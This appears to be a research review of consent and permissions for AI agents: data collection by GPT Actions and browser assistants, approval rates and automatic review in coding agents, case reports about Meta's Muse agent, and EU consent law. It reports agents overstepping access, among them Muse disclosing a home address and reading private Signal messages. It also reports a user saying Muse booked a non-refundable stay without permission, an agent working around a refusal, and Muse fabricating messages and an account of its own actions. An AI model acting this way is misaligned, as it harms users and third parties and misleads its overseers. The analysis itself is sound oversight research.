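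Surveys about what people would delegate can reach more people but have a similar selection problem. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), for example, recruited only US adults who had already used AI agents, so it would miss anyone who avoids them because of privacy. The privacy paradox is another reason to be careful with such answers, since a person who says they would never let an agent read their messages may still approve it when asked for permission.

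*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) is based on interviews and a survey of people who work in software. Participants understood agents mainly through what they could see, and how closely they watched depended on the risk, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. They wanted to know whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The paper recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user has asked it to do. The prompts in Yan's study described each action and gave the amount, recipient or data involved. An obvious next experiment is to add a line saying whether the action was part of the user's request.

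## Measurements of assistants in use

The agent in Yan's experiment followed a script and couldn't spend anyone's money. Researchers can study real assistants by recording the data that the software sends over the network, and companies can count their users' clicks. These measurements cover far more people than a laboratory study and don't depend on what people say they would do. But they can't show what users understood, because an approval looks the same in a log whether the user thought about it or pressed the return key out of habit.

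### Third-party tools in ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT store offers GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised by other people. Some contain *Actions*, tools that send data to an outside service. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (Wu, Jaff and colleagues, 2024), a study from Umar Iqbal's group at Washington University in St. Louis, covers about 119,000 GPTs collected in May 2024, which contained 4,592 different Actions.

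Each Action comes with a written specification that describes the data it takes. The researchers had a language model sort these descriptions into 145 types of data, and human reviewers judged its choices correct for about 92% of a random sample. Half of the Actions took at least five items of data, and a fifth took at least ten.

OpenAI prohibited Actions from collecting passwords and other credentials, but 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions had one that collected them. Most of these collected API keys, the codes that let a program use an online service, while 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords. Only 4.6% of all GPTs had Actions, so about 0.4% of the whole collection broke this rule.

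Actions that took more data than they needed are harder to count, and Wu, Jaff and colleagues give examples instead of a percentage. A GPT called Healthy Chef had one Action that found recipes and another that served advertisements. The recipe Action took only the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but the advertising Action took the user's whole question, including any details about their health. Breaking OpenAI's rule doesn't always mean taking unnecessary data. For example, a task manager that demands a calendar password breaks the rule, but it does need some way to access the calendar.

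Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy, so even users who read the policies would seldom have learned everything an Action took. However, the study counts the data Actions could receive according to their specifications, and it weights unused and popular GPTs equally.

The figures also predate ChatGPT's current catalogue of apps. In 2024, OpenAI said it might not review what developers published, but it does review the newer apps. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) counted 122 of these in December 2025 and 888 by the beginning of May 2026. A reviewer should easily catch an app that openly asks for passwords, but one that collects more data than it needs is easier to miss, particularly in a month like March 2026, when OpenAI added 369 apps, about twelve a day.

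### Browser assistants

Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, recorded the data sent by ten assistants that run as Chrome extensions and answer questions about web pages. Each extension had between 30,000 and 4 million installations. The researchers intercepted all traffic between the browser and the internet while they visited ten public websites, such as CNN and Wikipedia, and ten that required a login, including a mail account, a bank and a university health portal. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then asked a question about it.

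None of the extensions appeared to monitor ordinary browsing, but when the researchers asked for a summary, most sent the page's text to their companies' servers, even from private pages. An extension called Harpa sent the full page from all 20 sites, although it was listed in Chrome's store as not collecting user data. Another, Merlin, also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax site.

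An assistant that runs on a company's servers has to receive a medical record to summarise it, but sending data to other companies is harder to justify. Merlin passed users' questions to Google Analytics, and Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, another company that analyses how people use software.

Two extensions had stronger privacy protections. Wiseone asked for consent on each new website. Perplexity's sent only the page's address to its server, which then fetched the page itself and so couldn't read anything behind a login. This protects people who never think about privacy, but the assistant can't help with a private page even when the user wants it to.

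The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles. They invented a wealthy young man from southern California who liked horses, revealed these facts in various ways and then asked the assistants about him. When they revealed the facts through searches, four of the ten extensions learned all five (his location, age, gender, wealth and interests) and still used them in a new browser tab.

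The study is good evidence that assistants reuse what people type, but not that these four extensions secretly built profiles from browsing. If an extension didn't respond to a search automatically, the researchers typed the fact into its chat, and users generally expect a chat assistant to remember what they tell it. Two of the four, Sider and Monica, also gave the expected answers about age and interests in a control test where the researchers had revealed nothing. When the researchers only visited web pages that hinted at the facts, none of the four did better than in the control test.

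The audit tested extension versions from March 2025 or earlier, and Chrome normally updates extensions automatically. It did not test Gemini in Chrome, Claude in Chrome, or Comet, the browser Perplexity has since released.

### Connectors and skills with too much access

The best measure of over-permissioning in connectors would compare the scopes each one requests with the scopes it uses. Nobody seems to have done this on a large scale, but several studies have measured something similar.

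*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 working connector servers that used the Model Context Protocol. About 30% used OAuth and 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, while many of the others let anyone use their tools. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 380 of 414 servers lacked OAuth. The results probably differ because the studies chose servers differently, and both include servers that may have few users.

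A server without OAuth usually has no consent screen or list of scopes. The user typically pastes in a key, which carries whatever rights its issuer gave it. This doesn't matter for a server that only reports the weather, but *Exposed by Design* also found 687 tools that appeared to let anyone run commands on the server's computer without logging in.

There is more evidence about *skills*, which are packages of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills and confirmed that 6,590, or 9.6%, included access or actions beyond what the user's task required. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found 94 skills that requested far more permissions than their stated function required. Its example is a skill that tidies up code but requests access to every file, any website and the computer's command line.

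The permissions a skill requests are a poor guide to what it can access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that a phone app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, but a skill's permission field doesn't restrict what the skill can access. So a skill that lists only one folder may be able to reach everything the agent can.

### How often people approve

Coding agents provide the best figures on approvals because they ask often and their makers log the answers. In the tests described in Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), the agent in Microsoft's code editor stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another. Longer jobs can involve many more steps. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a Microsoft study of GitHub Copilot, recorded 761 million model calls in 13 million sessions in June 2026, or about 59 per session, though many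 of these calls wouldn't have led to an approval request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

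OpenAI's post *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's own staff use Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 went beyond the area where Codex can work freely and would have required the user's approval. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of these, or 99%. The post doesn't give an approval rate for people.

### The move to standing grants

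Many users eventually stop answering permission prompts one by one. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). That share exceeds 40% after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's report on the same data, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

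Growing trust is one possible reason. Anthropic also mentions that manual approval was the default, so some people may have disliked it all along but taken a while to change it. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually keen users, and they may have been more willing to approve everything from the start.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that always allowed certain commands. Many of these rules covered far more than they appeared to. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes or uploads files. Anthropic says 5% allowed all commands outright and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which are nearly equivalent. It's unclear whether these are percentages of all active users, in which case almost half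 had given such broad access, or only of those with rules, in which case about a quarter had.

Trębacz and colleagues found the same Python rule among a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI. These users work at an AI company and probably know what Python can do, so they probably just wanted the prompts to stop. Products have also made broad permissions easier to grant. In March 2026, GitHub let Copilot users in Microsoft's editor pick a permission level for a whole session, including one called "Bypass Approvals" (GitHub, 2026).

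Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. In February, Anthropic took this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work. The common reasons were mostly that Claude needed correction or technical information, was slow, or had done enough. The Decoder's list of reasons doesn't include Claude accessing something it shouldn't. People may therefore supervise the quality of the work closely without paying much attention to what Claude accesses.

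### What a high approval rate means

By August, Anthropic was making automatic review the default, and it argued that a 97% approval rate suggests many users click without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 990 | 960 of 990 |
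| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Most permission requests are probably reasonable. In Anthropic's February data on software that other companies had built with its models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions, and the data don't come from Claude Code's permission prompts, but they suggest that a careful user would rarely need to refuse one.

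Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they don't approve everything. This is only weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command, since they may reject a plan just to have the work done differently.

Some permission prompts don't give users enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports about agents and users' files that the paper analyses, 31 involved uninformative prompts like this, and 80 involved automatic approval. People mostly write such reports after something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often approval leads to harm.

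Refusing may also seem pointless to users. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit.

The strongest evidence of inattention comes from a kind of experiment that the phone studies lacked. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

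The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. People who got through 50 prompts may also have been fast clickers from the start, which could also explain the decline. Even so, the command was obvious enough that a refusal rate of 13.6% is hard to explain if most testers were reading the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

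Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In the company's earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, it blocked 83%. Anthropic wrote then that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automatic check was "arguably a regression". The comparison with the testers suggests that few people review actions that carefully.

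Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users chose the mode themselves and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

A high approval rate can mean that users are inattentive or that the requests are reasonable, so researchers need to measure approval of harmful and harmless requests separately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) measured both in an experiment. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of legitimate ones, so they were paying some attention, but not enough to rely on. With a prompt that gave more information and set out the consequences,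 they approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from the added information, which suggests that uninformative prompts were a major reason participants approved unsafe requests.

Companies could produce similar figures from real use. Independent reviewers could label a sample of logged requests as harmful or harmless without seeing the users' answers. Companies could also insert fake dangerous prompts into the sessions of users who had agreed to this, much as some employers send fake phishing emails. Recording how long users spend on each prompt would also help, though an expert may need only a second to recognise a safe command.

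### The effect of defaults

Default settings matter more if people rarely examine individual requests. OpenAI's form for building a GPT had web browsing and image generation ticked in advance, and 92.3% of GPTs in the GPT store included web browsing and 85.5% included image generation. Only 53% included the tool for running code. Wu, Jaff and colleagues suggest that the ticked boxes may explain the high figures, but builders may also have wanted web browsing more than the code tool.

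Experienced Claude Code users turned off manual approval about twice as often as new users, which suggests that a default influences people strongly at first and less later. People seem willing to abandon a default that keeps interrupting them. Users of OpenAI's Codex desktop app had to select automatic review, but by the end of April 2026 it accounted for most of the OpenAI staff's use of the app, measured by the amount of text processed.

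On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, while large organisations still had to opt in for the time being. Comparing take-up in the two groups before and after that date could provide a better test of the default's effect. It wouldn't isolate that effect entirely, because Anthropic had stopped charging for the automatic check on some plans a week earlier, and administrators at large organisations often choose settings for their employees.

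None of these figures measure how many people would connect their mail to an assistant if the connection were off by default. The closest large-scale comparison comes from advertising. Until April 2021, iPhone apps could track people across other companies' apps and websites unless the user turned this off in the settings, which most people hadn't done. Apple then required apps to ask first. Estimates of how many people agreed ranged from about a tenth to nearly half, partly because some analytics companies counted all users and others counted only those who had seen the prompt.

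More people would probably agree to connect a mailbox to an assistant than agree to tracking, because an assistant that can read mail is visibly more useful, while tracking gives users little they can see in return. But little can be inferred from a setting that people have left on, since many who had never turned tracking off refused it as soon as an app had to ask.

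## Case reports from Meta's Muse agent

Approval rates don't measure what happens to people who grant more access than they intended. Some of the most detailed accounts of this from 2026 concern Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in the US on 8 September. Muse can send emails, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate prices, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Paul (2026) reported in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters investigation, that Muse had been downloaded more than 10 million times by mid-November. Meta had disclosed that about a quarter of the people who had set up an account used it each day.

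### What Meta promised about access

Meta promised in its launch statement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), that users would choose which apps Muse connects to and how much access it gets. For example, they can allow it to read mail but not send it, or to do both. They can change the access or disconnect a service at any time. Meta also wrote that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase, and shows "a complete audit trail" of what it has done and plans to do.

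Muse runs in Meta's data centres on a *virtual machine*, a separate computer that exists only as software. A second program on the same machine, Sentinel, controls everything Muse sends out. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises each action and asks the user only if it finds none.

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. To limit prompt fatigue, Muse lets lower-risk tasks go ahead once the user has authorised them. This is reasonable, but it makes each early approval more important.

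Meta's *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) states that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and describes a design meant to limit the damage, especially from prompt injection. Meta pays up to $130,000 for a report of a successful injection that affects one user. However, none of the accounts of the incidents below mentions an attacker, and a defence against hostile text does little to prevent a disclosure that the user's own settings allow.

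The launch statement discusses the apps that people connect but doesn't mention device permissions, such as access to a phone's notifications, which users also grant when they set up Muse. The Reuters investigation focused on those permissions.

### Matt Robb's address

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, wanted to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. As an experiment, he let Muse handle the sale. Within a day, a buyer he didn't know was outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, tells the story for the Associated Press. Together with the published descriptions of Sentinel, it suggests the following sequence:

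1. Robb's Marketplace profile already contained a pickup address, which was his home.
2. When he first gave Muse access to the profile, he chose "always allow".
3. A buyer made an offer, and Muse accepted it and agreed to a pickup.
4. The buyer asked for the address, and Muse sent it. Sentinel presumably found that the standing grant covered the message, so Robb saw no prompt.
5. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, while Robb still knew nothing about the visit.

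The buyer drove half an hour and left angry, without the keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*.

Robb had thought that Muse would check with him before it accepted an offer or shared his address, whatever he had allowed. This was understandable, because Meta lists sending an email among its examples of actions that need a check, and a message inviting a stranger to someone's home seems more sensitive than most emails. On 28 September, Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating and that nobody yet knew whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Robb later learned that the disclosure resulted from the "always allow" grant. If so, the permission system worked as Meta built it, and the failure was that the grant covered more than Robb thought.

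In Muse's defence, Robb had entered his address so that buyers could collect things. But he had no say over which buyer came or when, and he didn't know that anyone was coming. A friend selling the keyboard for him would have told him. A permission that let Muse haggle freely but required his approval before it arranged a pickup could have given him both convenience and control. Meta's description to Axios suggests that Muse can support such limits, though the Associated Press doesn't record which options Robb saw when he chose "always allow".

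Muse also seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item, and Meta acknowledged the error. Narrower access to Marketplace wouldn't have prevented this, because Muse needed to discuss prices to do its job. Software outside the model would have to check each offer before sending it to enforce his minimum.

Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knows where he lives. Robb would consider using Muse again.

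### Jason Aten's messages

Robb had agreed to more access than he realised. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse had read his messages after he had refused permission.

TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* quotes the account of the writer, Aten. He was discussing the new iPhones with Stephen Robles, his podcast co-host. Moments later, Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. The notification also mentioned a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten remembered explicitly refusing Muse access to his messages.

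Meta rejected the report. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, wrote that the Messages integration in the Mac app was "entirely opt-in". A user had to turn on two settings, Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse, before Muse could read anything. Aten told readers he had turned on neither.

IT之家's *Meta否认AI智能体Muse未经许可读取用户私信* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a fuller explanation from David Singleton, an executive at Meta's Superintelligence Labs. He said Muse greys out its options for Messages while Full Disk Access is off. Turning on Full Disk Access opens the Mac's own settings, where the user has to confirm the choice by hand, and Muse then restarts. Singleton argued even a bug in Muse couldn't get past these protections. But Aten said Full Disk Access was off when Muse read his messages.

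Reece (2026), another developer, tested part of Meta's claim in *Muse privacy and trust* by adding code to the Mac version of Micro.blog, which, like Muse, runs outside the macOS sandbox. The code tried to open the database where Messages stores conversations, and macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to have the app read the database by controlling a program that did have Full Disk Access, such as Terminal. macOS displayed a prompt asking whether to allow this, and Aten would have noticed such a prompt.

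Reece was "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the Messages database without permission, and the two tests support that well. But a program can read a conversation in an open window without the database, by taking screenshots or using the Mac's accessibility functions, and neither of the settings Stone named controls those functions. In November, the Reuters testers found Muse reading Signal messages on a Mac this way. Nobody has shown that it did the same on Aten's computer, but the denial and Reece's tests don't rule it out.

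When Aten asked Muse what had happened, it told him that it had been reading his notifications. Reece considers this explanation a clear hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. TechRadar wrote that Muse "lied", which implies an intent to deceive. A language model can produce a plausible account of its past actions without consulting any record of them, so asking an agent what it has read is a poor way to find out. The explanation may have been partly true by accident. The Mac has no ordinary permission that lets an assistant read other apps' notifications, but a screenshot can capture a message preview that appears on screen.

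It is still unclear whether Muse read Aten's messages and, if it did, how it got access and whether any permission covered that access. Aten may have granted a permission during setup and forgotten. Prange and colleagues found that Android users often don't know which permissions their apps have. If he is right that he granted nothing relevant, either Muse or macOS has a fault that nobody has publicly identified. Pure invention seems less likely, because the notification referred to a conversation he was having at the time.

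Reece points out that such an event is hard to reconstruct afterwards. An audit trail should make this easier. If Muse's trail recorded where the suggestion for the column came from, that entry would settle most of the dispute.

### Signal messages

The evidence that Muse could read Signal is stronger, because people other than the original user reproduced it. Paul reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. One employee, who used Muse on her own phone, received a reminder to answer her sister's Signal message. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones.

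Reuters described the incident to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. Together they asked Muse to read Signal messages on different operating systems.

On an Android phone, Signal decrypted the incoming message and showed its text in a notification, which Muse had permission to read. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean Muse broke Signal's encryption. The route exposes only what a notification displays, not someone's whole message history. Signal users can hide message text from notifications, but they then have to open the app to see what each message is about.

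On an Apple laptop, Muse used screenshots and accessibility functions. This method could give broader access, since software that can operate another app's window may be able to open older conversations too. Apple has since moved to restrict this method.

On an iPhone, the same requests failed, probably because iOS doesn't let another company's assistant read Signal's notifications or window. Bot Mutiny cautions that this result applies to the testers' setup and may not hold for every future device or version.

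On both the Android phone and the Mac, Muse bypassed Meta's Connector tool, where users choose which apps to link. A user who checked the tool would have found no connection to Signal and could reasonably have concluded that Muse couldn't read Signal messages. Muse also runs in the cloud, so the text of a Signal message has to leave the device before the agent can use it, and the employee's sister had no say in either the access or the transfer.

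The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, whereas the employee in the original incident received a reminder she hadn't requested. The tests therefore show that Muse's permissions were sufficient to read the messages, but only the employee's post and her colleague's similar experience suggest that Muse used those permissions without being asked.

Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples in the Reuters report "isolated incidents". He said the company tests Muse extensively and keeps improving its protections, and that Muse can access other apps only through permissions users explicitly grant.

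The statement about permissions may be literally true, since the employee may have turned on notification access during setup and forgotten. But someone who lets an assistant read notifications may be thinking of parcel deliveries and calendar alerts. Turning on access doesn't show that they understood it would include private messages from an app they had never connected.

The Signal access is harder to accept as "isolated" because the testers could reproduce it on request, and the notification permission probably works in much the same way on other Android phones. Smalley (2026) reports in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* that Signal announced countermeasures two days after the investigation appeared, but they target the assistants built into phones.

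### Bank balances and other people's chats

Some of the other internal posts may not involve access at all, though they look like cases of excessive access. One employee used Muse to get weather and tide information for fishing. In early November, Muse added an unrelated line to one of these chats, listing his balances as $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never shared a bank account with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to somebody else. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made or products they hadn't ordered. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse also offered to message a seller about a coffee table, in what an employee called "not my conversation".

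If Muse had mixed up accounts and sent people each other's data, this would be a serious security failure and would contradict Meta's promise that each user's virtual machine is isolated from the others. Muse may instead have made the messages up. Roberts said that many of them were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team had told colleagues that built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to invent messages in response, often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

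Reuters couldn't establish which explanation was right. The model could plausibly have invented the messages, because a model that has to produce a message may do so even when there is nothing to report. The exact amounts don't make this less likely, since models easily generate precise figures. But the explanation comes from the company that would be responsible for a leak, and Roberts said it applied to "many" of the messages, not all. Meta could check whether any user had connected accounts with those balances, although its policies don't allow it to look inside users' virtual machines.

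The recipients could not have prevented these messages by changing what Muse could access. Muse either invented the balances, in which case it read no private data, or reported another person's real balances, which that person had at most agreed to share with their own agent. But invented messages make real access harder to recognise, because an employee who gets an unexpected reminder about a Signal message can't tell from the reminder alone whether Muse read the message or made it up.

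In another post, an employee said that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If accurate, this contradicts Meta's promise that Muse checks before making purchases. The published accounts don't say whether the employee had earlier given permission that covered the booking.

### Which tests of control failed

The table applies the five tests of meaningful control to the three main cases. For Aten, it assumes that his account is correct.

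| Test | Robb's address | Aten's messages | Signal messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user understands the grant | Failed: he expected Muse to check with him first | Not at issue, because he had refused | Failed: the employee didn't know that Muse could read them |
| The user can refuse it | No sign of failure | Failed: the refusal had no effect | Unclear: she didn't recall being asked |
| The user can limit it to the task | Failed in practice: one grant covered every buyer | Failed: Muse used messages for a task he hadn't set | Failed in practice: device permissions reached an app she hadn't connected |
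| The user can see it being used | Failed: he found out after the buyer had come | Failed: Muse's explanation was unreliable | Failed: she found out from a reminder |
| The user can withdraw it | Partly: he disconnected Muse, but the buyer had the address | Not tested | Not tested |

If Meta is right about Aten, the main failure belongs in the first row. He would have turned on both settings without understanding or remembering it, despite a confirmation in the Mac's settings and a restart of the app. That would be a less alarming software fault, but it would suggest that someone can go through several confirmations in a row without knowing what they have granted.

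In every case, the person learned what Muse was doing only after it had acted, when a buyer appeared at the house or an unexpected message arrived on the screen. If Muse had read the Signal message without mentioning it, the employee would have had no reason to investigate. An audit trail helps someone who already suspects something, but Robb needed to know about the pickup before it happened. A short notice with the time and the buyer's name would have been enough, even without a request for approval.

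### How common the failures are

Two or three good case reports can show that a kind of failure happens, and sometimes how, but not how often. If one in 10,000 of Muse's 10 million downloads led to an incident like Robb's, there would be 1,000 such incidents, while a rate of one in a million would mean ten. The press could easily run the same story in either case.

The people who reported these cases were also unusually likely to be heard. Robb reviews technology, Aten writes a column, and many of the employees' posts came from a group that Meta uses to collect complaints about Muse. This may make the failures look more common than they are. Unnoticed access has the opposite effect, because no one reports an assistant that reads a private message and does nothing visible with it. The cases do not show which effect is larger.

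The Signal tests support a somewhat broader conclusion because they depend much more on how the permissions work than on one person's memory or a rare model error. But the successful tests Paul describes involved an Android phone and an Apple laptop, and they don't show how many Muse users had granted the same permissions or how often Muse used them without a request.

Meta is in the best position to find out. It could report how many Android users have given Muse access to notifications and how many have since turned it off. Sentinel already checks everything Muse sends out, so Meta could also use it to count how often Muse sends a home address to a stranger under an "always allow" grant without the user seeing the message first.

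## What the law requires of consent to an assistant's access

Matt Robb's "always allow" let Muse send his address to a buyer. Whether that permission also counts as legal consent depends on where the user lives. EU law sets conditions that consent must meet before a company can rely on it. US federal law has no general set of conditions, and courts there mostly ask whether a company misled people, intercepted their messages or got into a computer it had no right to use.

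### The European conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets a company process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, including consent. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of the person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear action. The company must be able to prove it obtained consent, and the user must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The UK has kept almost identical rules.

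The EU's Court of Justice worked out much of what these words mean in cases about cookies and social networks, so applying them to assistants takes some inference. Two good test cases are an "always allow" answer on an approval card and a grant of the `gmail.readonly` scope, which gives access to all 20,000 messages in the dentist example.

Consent isn't freely given if the user has to accept uses of their data that the service doesn't need. In a 2023 ruling on Meta's advertising, the court held that users must be able to refuse such uses without giving up the whole service. "Always allow" meets this standard fairly easily if the user is also offered "allow once". Consent to mailbox access is more doubtful when a product bundles it with other access. Gemini's single Workspace connection, for example, includes the mailbox even for someone who only wants help with their calendar. Consent is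 also harder to rely on at work, because employees can seldom refuse their employer without worrying about the consequences. With Anthropic's auto-connect, employees may never be asked, so the employer needs a different legal ground.

"Always allow" is most likely to fail the requirement that consent be specific. Consent must be for a stated purpose, but "always allow" also covers later actions whose purposes nobody has stated. Access to a whole mailbox could meet the requirement, because it concerns what the data is for, not how many messages there are. A separate rule, *data minimisation*, limits the amount of data. It allows a company to process only what its purpose requires, whatever the user has agreed to. A company may need to search 20,000 messages to find one, but it doesn't need to keep copies of the others.

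For consent to be informed, the user must at least know who will process the data and why. Google's consent screen names the assistant and describes the scope, but the purposes are usually in the assistant's own privacy policy. The legal test is whether the company gave the information clearly, not whether each user understood it, so the poor understanding found in the phone studies probably wouldn't invalidate consent by itself.

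A click is normally unambiguous consent, while silence and pre-ticked boxes are not, as the court confirmed in a 2019 case about cookies. A company therefore can't rely on consent for a feature that is on by default. It is less clear whether a click counts when the user is tired of prompts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, acknowledges this fatigue in its guidelines on consent, but leaves companies to solve it and doesn't say at what point a click stops counting.

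Both grants may also fail because consent can be harder to withdraw than to give. "Always allow" takes one tap, but undoing it can mean finding one setting in the assistant and another at the account provider. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, but the company must then erase data that it has no other legal ground for keeping.

Mailboxes also contain data that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as the dentist's letter. For health data, a company that relies on consent needs *explicit* consent, and "View your email messages and settings" doesn't mention health. Under the 2023 ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rule covers the whole set.

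### When a company can do without consent

A company that shows an "Allow" button may not need the user's consent in the legal sense, because it can rely on its contract with the user if the processing is necessary to perform it. The Court of Justice reads this narrowly and requires the processing to be objectively indispensable. Searching the mailbox for an appointment probably qualifies if the user asked for that. Tapping "Allow" is then an instruction and a technical safeguard, and it doesn't have to meet the legal conditions for consent. Training a model on the messages isn't indispensable to finding an appointment, so the company can't rely on the contract for that.

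The other common ground is *legitimate interest*. The company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that this ground could cover the development of a conversational AI system. In May 2025, a court in Cologne relied on this ground when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. Private mail is much harder to justify on this ground, since people who write to one person don't expect a company to learn from it.

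A company that relies on consent must wait for users to agree before its assistant accesses their data, while one that relies on legitimate interest may start without asking, and users who dislike it have to object. Neither contract nor legitimate interest is enough for health data.

### Data read from the user's own device

A second EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects information stored on a person's device, whether or not the information is personal. Anyone who wants to read it needs the user's consent, and a legitimate interest is not enough. The two exceptions are access for transmitting a communication and access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested.

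This rule therefore applies when an assistant gets a reminder by opening the mail folder on a laptop or reading a notification, but not when it fetches the same reminder from Gmail's server. The EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants applied the second exception to carrying out a user's request, but not to using what the user had said to improve the software. By that reasoning, an assistant needs no separate consent to read a notification that the user has asked about. It would be much harder to argue that a user explicitly requested an unprompted reminder to answer a sister's Signal message.

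In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The rule on personal data stored on devices would move into the GDPR, and users could refuse consent with a single click. After a refusal, the company couldn't ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Websites would also have to respect choices that a browser sends automatically, which would make a signal like Do Not Track legally binding.

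Other parts of the package would help AI companies. They would confirm that legitimate interest can cover developing and running AI systems, with a right to object, and relax the ban on sensitive data that ends up in these systems incidentally. The proposal would therefore reduce how often companies have to ask for consent, while also making refusals easier and longer-lasting. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree before any of it becomes law.

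### Other people in the inbox

The GDPR doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal or household capacity, so someone who searches their own inbox for an appointment doesn't have to justify the search to the senders. Having an assistant do the search probably doesn't change that.

In 2003, the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had described colleagues on a public website, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The exemption doesn't cover a plumber's correspondence with customers, because that is business. An agent could also take its user outside the exemption, for example by posting on a public page something a friend wrote in a private message.

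The exemption also applies only to the user. Under the GDPR's preamble, the law still covers companies that provide the means for household processing, so the assistant's maker needs its own legal ground for handling what the senders wrote. It has no contract with them, and the user can't consent for them, so that ground is usually legitimate interest.

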